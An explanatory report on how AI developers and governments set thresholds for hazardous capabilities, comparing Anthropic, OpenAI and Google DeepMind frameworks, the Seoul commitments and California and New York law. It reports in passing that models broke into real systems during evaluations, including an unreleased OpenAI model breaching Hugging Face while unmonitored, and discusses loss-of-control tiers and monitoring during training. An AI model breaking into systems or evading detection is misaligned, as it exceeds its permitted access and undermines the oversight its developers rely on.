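# Setting thresholds for hazardous AI capabilities and training data

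## What a threshold is and what it is meant to trigger

A threshold for a hazardous AI capability is a line that a developer or government sets in advance. A model that crosses it must come under stronger controls, called safeguards. These include securing the model against theft, restricting who may use it, monitoring what users do with it and training it to refuse certain requests. Thresholds mostly apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Frontier AI developers began publishing policies that contain thresholds in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

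Crossing a threshold need not trigger all of these at once. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as predefined points at which a model's potential risks warrant deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards.

### The parts of a threshold

Suppose a developer worries that its model might help someone with no training in hacking shut down a hospital's computers. The developer cannot measure that harm while the model is still under development, because the attack has not happened. Instead, it measures how often novices using the model break into a practice network, compared with novices who have only a search engine and textbooks. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift. The developer then chooses a threshold, for instance that novices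 with the model succeed in more than one attempt in ten and clearly more often than the other group, and tests whether the model reaches it. If it does, the developer applies a control, such as offering the model only to security firms it has vetted.

A weakness in any one of these parts limits how reliable the threshold can be. For example, the substitute overstates the harm if the practice network lacks the staff a real hospital might have watching for intruders. It can also understate the harm, as when the novices in a trial give up after an afternoon.

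*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example that shows how much detail a threshold needs. The example is about chemical and biological weapons, but other thresholds can be structured the same way. The dangerous ability is to advise a malicious person well enough that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The notes explain that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Changing any of these details changes the threshold. For example, a model that can help a student break into a hospital network in six months may be of little help to a student who has only a weekend.

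In the ideal experiment, determined people without expertise would attempt the whole attack, some with the model and some without. Nobody can run this experiment for a biological weapon, because it would mean making and releasing one. A cyberattack is easier to rehearse, but recruiting novices and giving them weeks to try still takes time and money. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cheaper approach, in which a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises participants over a chat channel. Testers can then use the transcripts to find where people get stuck and turn those places into automatic questions. Most tests in use when the piece appeared were simpler still, setting the model a task strictly easier than the dangerous one, such as answering questions about the subject. A model that fails an easy quiz on network security would probably be little help in a cyberattack, but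 passing doesn't establish that it would be useful.

### Training and release

How a developer makes a model determines where it can take measurements. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material, which give it broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to suit it to a task or shape its behavior, including getting it to refuse harmful requests.

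The release condition is how people can access the model. The developer may keep it for internal use, open it to vetted customers, or offer it to the public through an API, an interface that lets outside users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. It may also publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. In the hospital example, a developer that offers the model through an API can watch for suspicious requests and close an account. Once the weights are public it can do neither, and, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, anyone who has them may be able to undo the refusal training. The same level of ability may therefore call for quite different controls depending on how the model is released.

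### Kinds of threshold

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lists capability, compute and risk thresholds as the mechanisms people commonly recommend. Thresholds can also be set on training data. These four types differ in how far along the path from training to harm the measurement is made.

| Kind of threshold | Quantity measured | In the cyberattack example | Cause or consequence |
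|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used in training, in FLOP | The size of the training run | Cause |
| Data | Number or share of hazardous examples in the training material | How many documents contain working attack code | Cause |
| Capability | What the model can do, or help a person do | How often novices with the model break into the practice network | Consequence of training, cause of harm |
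| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | How many hospitals attackers are likely to shut down in a year, and for how long | Consequence |

The quantities at the top of the table are the easiest to obtain early. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run and count the documents before training starts. This is why compute has become the common first filter for deciding which models need further oversight. Raman and colleagues cite as examples the European Union's AI Act and the American Executive Order 14110, which was revoked in January 2025. But a large training run is not itself a harm, and the link between training compute and harm can weaken. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that developers can now improve a model's answers by using more compute to generate them, which a limit on training compute does not count.

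The case that data thresholds measure something dangerous is stronger. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data prevented models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Such results show that the data is a cause of that knowledge, but not how many hazardous documents are too many. Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether a company had kept to a limit, because companies usually disclose little about the data they use.

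Risk is what people ultimately care about, but it is the hardest quantity to estimate. For hospital shutdowns, one has to guess how many people would try to cause them, how good the hospitals' defences are and how fast those defences will improve. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range when the decision-maker wants a single threshold. Developers use capability as a proxy because it is easier to estimate, but Raman and colleagues describe it as an imperfect one. A model poses more risk if ten million people can use it than if ten can, even though its ability to help a novice is the same.

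A developer might try to combine risk and capability thresholds by first fixing the risk it will accept and then working out what level of capability would exceed it. The second step is difficult. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions connected with the 2025 AI Action Summit in France, records that several participants raised the problem of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

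### Dose and response

Whichever quantity a developer measures, it still has to choose a threshold, and it matters whether that quantity has a natural one. Toxicologists study this question by plotting response against dose. The dose is the measured amount of exposure, such as milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day. The response is the measured effect, such as the share of exposed animals that fall ill. The important part of the resulting curve is its shape near zero.

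LibreTexts' *Dose-Response Assessment*, a textbook chapter, explains that for effects other than cancer, such as nerve damage, toxicologists assume there is a dose below which the effect does not occur. For carcinogens, they generally assume that no such dose exists and that risk rises from the first unit. In the simplest model behind this assumption, the one-hit model, a single molecular event is enough to make a cell cancerous, so even a tiny exposure carries some chance of cancer.

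With a curve of the first shape, a regulator can set a limit below the point where the effect begins and expect no harm, unless that point was estimated wrongly. With the second, any limit above zero allows some harm, and somebody has to decide how much to accept. The limit then also depends heavily on a part of the curve that nobody has observed, because experiments use high doses and people are exposed to low ones. The LibreTexts chapter gives the concentrations of the pesticide chlordane in drinking water that correspond, under different models, to one cancer death per million people over a lifetime. The concentration is 50 micrograms per litre under one model, 2 under another, 0.07 under a third, and 0.03 under the one-hit model, so the choice of model alone changes the result by a factor of more than 1,600.

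In the cyberattack example, the dose could be the number of documents with working attack code in the training data, and the response could be the novices' success rate. There may be no effect until the model has seen enough documents to assemble a complete attack, or every document may help a little. These two cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a novice using the model has the same independent chance of completing each one. If that chance is 0.5, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). At 0.8 per step it succeeds 33 percent of the time, and at 0.9, 59 percent. Success seems to appear suddenly, even though the rate was never zero. A trial with twenty novices at 0.5 per step would more likely than not end without a single success, and the testers might well conclude that they were below the point where the effect begins.

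A threshold in toxicology is a feature of the dose-response curve, and whether it exists doesn't depend on what anyone decides. In AI policy, a threshold is a line that people draw, and they can draw it on a curve that has no bend.

### If-then commitments

A threshold has no effect until somebody promises to act when a model reaches it. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Under the Carnegie Endowment's version, adapted to the hospital example, if the model gives a novice a substantial chance of a successful attack, the developer may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting that help, and may store it only where thieves are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet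 these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

Because tests are uncertain and safeguards take time to build, the promise usually needs a buffer, so that the promised response begins when a model comes near the threshold. In practice, uncertainty alone can be enough to trigger the response. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because early warning tests had raised an alert or because they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. The second condition is much easier to meet than showing that a model has crossed the threshold.

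The arrangement is attractive mainly because people who disagree about the future can both accept it. Someone who expects models to turn novices into capable attackers next year can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks that will never happen, because the sceptic expects to pay for some tests and little else. A company's security staff can also learn from the commitment what they need to have ready, and for what kind of model.

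The Carnegie Endowment piece favours the approach but raises several serious objections to it. Voluntary promises are unlikely to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. To keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones, the piece allows for an escape clause, under which a company may stop complying if a rival outside the arrangement is close to building more capable models. This releases the company from its promise just when competition is fiercest, though it seems reasonable from the company's point of view. The approach also works best where prevention is feasible and the harm is a distinct catastrophe, such as an attack that closes a hospital. It is less suited to a gradual increase in slightly more convincing fraudulent emails, because no single model or date marks the point at which to act.

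### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, by METR's count.

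Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to monitor how close a model is to those thresholds. They must explain how they decided on the thresholds, give specific examples, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. They must say in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

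The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" means that the risk remaining after safeguards are in place has to stay below the threshold. A model that could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital, but that reliably refuses to and is kept on well-guarded servers, may be over a capability threshold and still within the Seoul commitments.

The commitments don't specify how much help to a novice attacker is too much. They allow thresholds to be defined by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, and add only that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". They are voluntary and name no outside body to make that assessment. Governments meant to fill part of this gap. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

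The companies' own frameworks have tended to use capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and find that these frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Many of the actions they describe depend on what a model can do, so the wording of each capability threshold largely determines when a company has to act.

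## How developers' safety frameworks define their capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with its own capability thresholds. The thresholds differ enough in wording that a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, which the company has said it will rewrite. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

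OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic lists its thresholds in a table, alongside what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

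OpenAI tracks only dangers that meet five criteria. The model must have a plausible path to causing the harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be on the scale just described. It must also be impossible to cause at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, the harm must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which does not meet them.

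### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI both set a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. A model reaches Anthropic's equivalent, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that guides a novice through making a known poison, but can't help them spread it, could therefore reach High but not CB-1.

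Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly". Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices (one in 10,000) or all of them. The Carnegie Endowment's example, by contrast, suggested a success rate of more than 10 percent.

Anthropic describes its higher threshold, CB-2, in much more detail. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that could use the model to design, test and release a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic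 (2026) explains in its version log that it revised this definition in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern".

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities rank as most dangerous. The second is that, once connected to the right equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help. CB-2 has no equivalent of the second condition.

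Both companies measure a model's help against what was available at a fixed date. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model would seem to add less than the last, because people could already get much of the same help from its predecessors.

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the resulting harm. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

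### Cyberattacks

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The rating is Critical if the model, with suitable tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In April 2025, Stein-Perlman thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met it.

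Google DeepMind again asks about added harm: whether the model gives enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Earlier versions of its policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and put off deciding on a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

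Part of this danger may fall under Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that helps a criminal attack a hospital from outside would not cross this threshold. Anthropic can still forbid such help under its usage policy, but it has no capability threshold that requires stronger safeguards as models get better at helping with such attacks.

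### AI research

The companies set thresholds for faster AI research, though it isn't a harm in itself, because a developer whose models speed up its own research could build models with other dangerous abilities before its safeguards are ready.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. This may be shown by an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or by an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months.

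Anthropic also has two ways to reach its threshold. It does so if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, with automation as a plausible main cause. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in the effective scale of training, the gain becomes 81-fold (9 × 9). On speed alone, Anthropic's threshold comes well before OpenAI's fivefold Critical threshold.

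Google DeepMind has one capability level for models whose use substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates. It has another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

Anthropic considers what it expects as well as what it observes when applying its threshold, so it can meet the threshold before any existing model does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this happened in November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

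### What each threshold triggers

The frameworks differ in what a company must do at a threshold and in when it must do it.

| Threshold | What it triggers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted exemptions, rewards for finding weaknesses, protection of the weights | While users can reach the model or thieves could take it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection | As for CB-1 |
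| Anthropic, AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports | No single stage; mostly development and internal use |
| OpenAI, biological High | Security controls; safeguards against misuse | Controls during development; safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI, cyber High | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model | As above, and before large-scale internal use |
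| OpenAI, AI research High | Security controls | During development |
| OpenAI, Critical in any area | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | During development, whatever the plans for release |
| Google DeepMind, biological and cyber | Security measures; a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable | Before general release |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | The same | Also before large-scale internal use |

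None of these thresholds stops a training run before it begins, because each describes what a model can do and there is no model to test yet. OpenAI comes closest, because it calls for extreme caution with models it forecasts will reach its Critical threshold.

The biggest gap is in internal use. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a model with High biological capability, but requires safeguards against misuse only before release. That timing suits dangers from customers better than cases where the model itself may cause harm, which is why OpenAI adds a requirement for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. Stein-Perlman welcomed this attention to misalignment during internal use but wished that High capability in AI research triggered the same safeguards.

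### Ability and added harm

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by how much harm a model adds. A model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software without human help crosses OpenAI's High threshold even if nobody uses it for an attack.

Whether a model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what attackers would do with it. Suppose 100 gangs try to shut down a hospital each year, five succeed with the tools they already have, and each shutdown costs $10 million. If six succeed with the model, it adds one shutdown and $10 million in damage a year, which is probably far from the severe scale the threshold requires. Now suppose the model is no more capable, but is so easy to use that 10,000 more people try, with the same 6 percent chance of success. It then adds another 600 shutdowns and $6 billion in damage a year,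 and may well cross the threshold.

A model can also cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing OpenAI's. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI's cyber High threshold depends on automation, although models might enormously increase what human hackers can do before the models automate anything. If a thousand skilled hackers each became five times as productive, the added harm could be severe, even if people still did part of every attack.

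Google DeepMind can't observe added harm before release, so its testers still have to measure a model's ability and then judge what people would do with it. Added harm also depends on what other companies have released. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little harm, and every developer can make that argument about its own model.

OpenAI's biological High threshold also compares people with and without the model, but its baseline is 2021, so a rival's new release does not raise the threshold. OpenAI considers rivals later, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be.

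### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must base the tiers on capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

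OpenAI defines three tiers of capability. A Tier 1 model adds little to what people can find publicly, or gives limited technical help. The descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 for biological weapons and cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word. OpenAI also sets tiers for loss of control, based on how far a model can work alone and evade detection, but it calls most of these exploratory, and it has not set any tiers for harmful manipulation.

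The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet OpenAI did not lower the upper two capability tiers to match. If the tiers were derived from a limit on harm, they should have fallen when that limit became dozens of times lower. This suggests that OpenAI chose the descriptions of dangerous capabilities first and connected them only loosely to an amount of harm.

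The two frameworks operate side by side. OpenAI announced the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, as applying relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. It covers models above the compute thresholds set in law, mainly after OpenAI has released them, whereas the Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold and also applies during development at the Critical level. If residual risk is too high under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must add safeguards before it deploys the model. Astra meets the Critical cyber threshold, which has the same wording as Tier 3, so OpenAI would seem to need a fourth cyber tier to keep one that the model hasn't reached.

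### How the thresholds and promises have changed

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2 of the framework, promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Stein-Perlman replied that the phrase could be applied to any dangerous capability and that OpenAI never stated how sure it must be that safeguards work. The framework's text supports his criticism. OpenAI lists kinds of safeguards and ways to test them, but leaves its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, to decide whether they are enough, and top management can reject the panel's advice. Stein-Perlman also noted that OpenAI had replaced a promise of independent audits with a promise of outside evaluation when it considers this warranted. He called the new promise weaker but more honest, because he believed OpenAI had ignored the earlier one.

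Version 2 also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical capability model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a similar model is available elsewhere.

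Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model, when it had previously ruled out anything above medium risk. The change is smaller than that comparison suggests, because the older framework judged a model's risk with its safeguards in place, so a very capable model could still count as medium. Stein-Perlman considered that method inadequate because safeguards that block a direct question often fail when users try to get around them. He approved of the clause about rivals, mainly because OpenAI would have to admit publicly to using it, but he did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals.

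In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues, working with the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from across the twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had not set capability thresholds at which they would pause development. OpenAI would halt development at its Critical threshold, but this is at best a partial exception because the halt would end as soon as OpenAI had specified safeguards it considers adequate. The scores measure what companies had written, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

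Anthropic's next revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 of February 2026, went further in the direction the assessors had criticised. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the company could deploy or store a model past a threshold only with stronger safeguards in place, or, if it could not install them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. This commitment applied whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

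Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, but it weakens the promise in a close race, when outsiders would most want to rely on that promise. It is also hard to reconcile with the commitment Anthropic made at Seoul to hold back any model whose risk it could not keep below its thresholds. In version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause that is optional.

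Anthropic and OpenAI both make their safeguards depend on what rivals do, but only OpenAI's rule keeps the stronger protections in place when rivals' actions are unknown. OpenAI applies its full safeguards by default and may reduce them once it has confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous model. Anthropic follows its own plan by default and commits to the stricter industry-wide measures only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

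Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic treats AI research. In 2025 Anthropic had set a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue that the model's misalignment risks were under control. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. In version 3.4 the AI research threshold begins at replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The threshold for high-stakes settings now includes a similar argument about misalignment, but only as a recommendation to the industry that Anthropic expects to meet itself.

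Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with published goals on which it grades itself. One was to find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company's broader promise to make a "strong argument" for safety is less specific and so harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument is, and would like outside bodies to judge. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

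OpenAI announced its own revision on 18 August 2026, after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. The breach showed why this was needed, because it happened during testing, before any release could have triggered a safeguard against misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

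OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it uses tools in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluation of models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is one of its earlier models. This capability threshold is simpler than one that describes a dangerous ability, because OpenAI only has to judge whether a new model is at least as capable as one it already knows. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

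In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It had not done so when it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, so the safeguards for such a model appeared in separate announcements. Who was in charge of the framework at the time is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

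OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Version 2 still appears to be the latest published Preparedness Framework. The new reviews resemble the third version of Anthropic's framework in requiring the company to argue that each step is safe, whereas the older frameworks mostly depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

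## Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Developers have mostly defined their capability thresholds by describing an ability that sounds dangerous. Deriving a threshold from an acceptable amount of harm would give them a reason for setting it at a particular level. But each step of the derivation requires a number, and for some dangers nobody has those numbers.

### From acceptable risk to capability

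Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set out the argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper with the same title as the later account of the summit discussions. They begin with industries that already set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

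An AI company could use such a limit directly, by estimating the risk of each release and comparing it with the limit. Koessler and colleagues would rather use the limit mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Testers would then check each new model against that capability threshold, without having to estimate the expected harm again.

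A risk threshold measures what people ultimately care about, and it also gives different dangers a common unit. A company that writes its cyber and biological thresholds separately may, without noticing, tolerate ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to look at the estimated risk of a finished model and decide that this much is fine.

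A company can still bias the estimate, and a fixed limit gives it more reason to. This is easy to do because there are few past incidents, companies know what their models can do, and governments know more about who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody controls the overall estimate.

They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not yet determine them. Crossing a risk threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, rather than cancel a release. A company might also learn that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability is very beneficial or the estimate is poor.

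Deriving a capability threshold from an earlier risk estimate gives experts time to argue about the estimate before a finished model is waiting for release, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. If a guess about the number of attackers is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold derived from it will be wrong too, and it will look more certain than it is because testers will see only a pass mark.

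Choosing an acceptable level of risk is itself difficult. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that limits in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, so another industry's limit offers little guidance. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within twelve months leaves out a weapons project that takes three years. For dangers that already exist, Koessler and colleagues would limit the increase in risk and state it in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. They leave open whether the baseline should include models that rivals have released or are expected to release.

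Raman and colleagues focus more, in their February 2025 recommendations, on what to do while the estimates remain poor. They want a margin of safety, with developers acting at a "substantial" increase in risk rather than waiting for a severe one. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert ability. They also think developers should disregard refusal training and similar guardrails when applying some thresholds, since users can bypass or remove them. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which concern the risk that remains after safeguards.

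Raman and colleagues use "substantial" to mean more than detectable. A very large trial might show beyond doubt that a model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 5.5 percent, but they would not call that increase intolerable. They fear that if every measurable effect counted, developers would have a reason not to look for small ones. A small trial, on the other hand, can miss a substantial effect. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points, and a trial finds a rise of 6, with a confidence interval from 1 to 13. The average is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it, so Raman and colleagues would have the developer run a larger trial.

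Raman and colleagues would reject an intolerable risk whatever its benefits, whereas Koessler and colleagues would set a higher limit on risk where the benefits are greater. The stricter rule is less useful than it sounds, because Raman and colleagues don't put a number on most of their thresholds. For example, a model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. They leave it to regulators to decide how much harm is intolerable, and cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

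### Catastrophic harm in state law

Two American states have since supplied part of a number. California's SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier AI Act that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy. Under its definition, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident with one of two results:

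- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the earlier text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

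The incident must be large enough, and the model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. A ransomware attack would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however large the damage, if a gang directed every step and used a model to write the code.

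California and New York both exclude risks from lawful federal government activity and from publicly accessible information. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes these exclusions in the Californian act. Under the New York text, the information must be available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data), so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. Raman and colleagues recommend a similar comparison.

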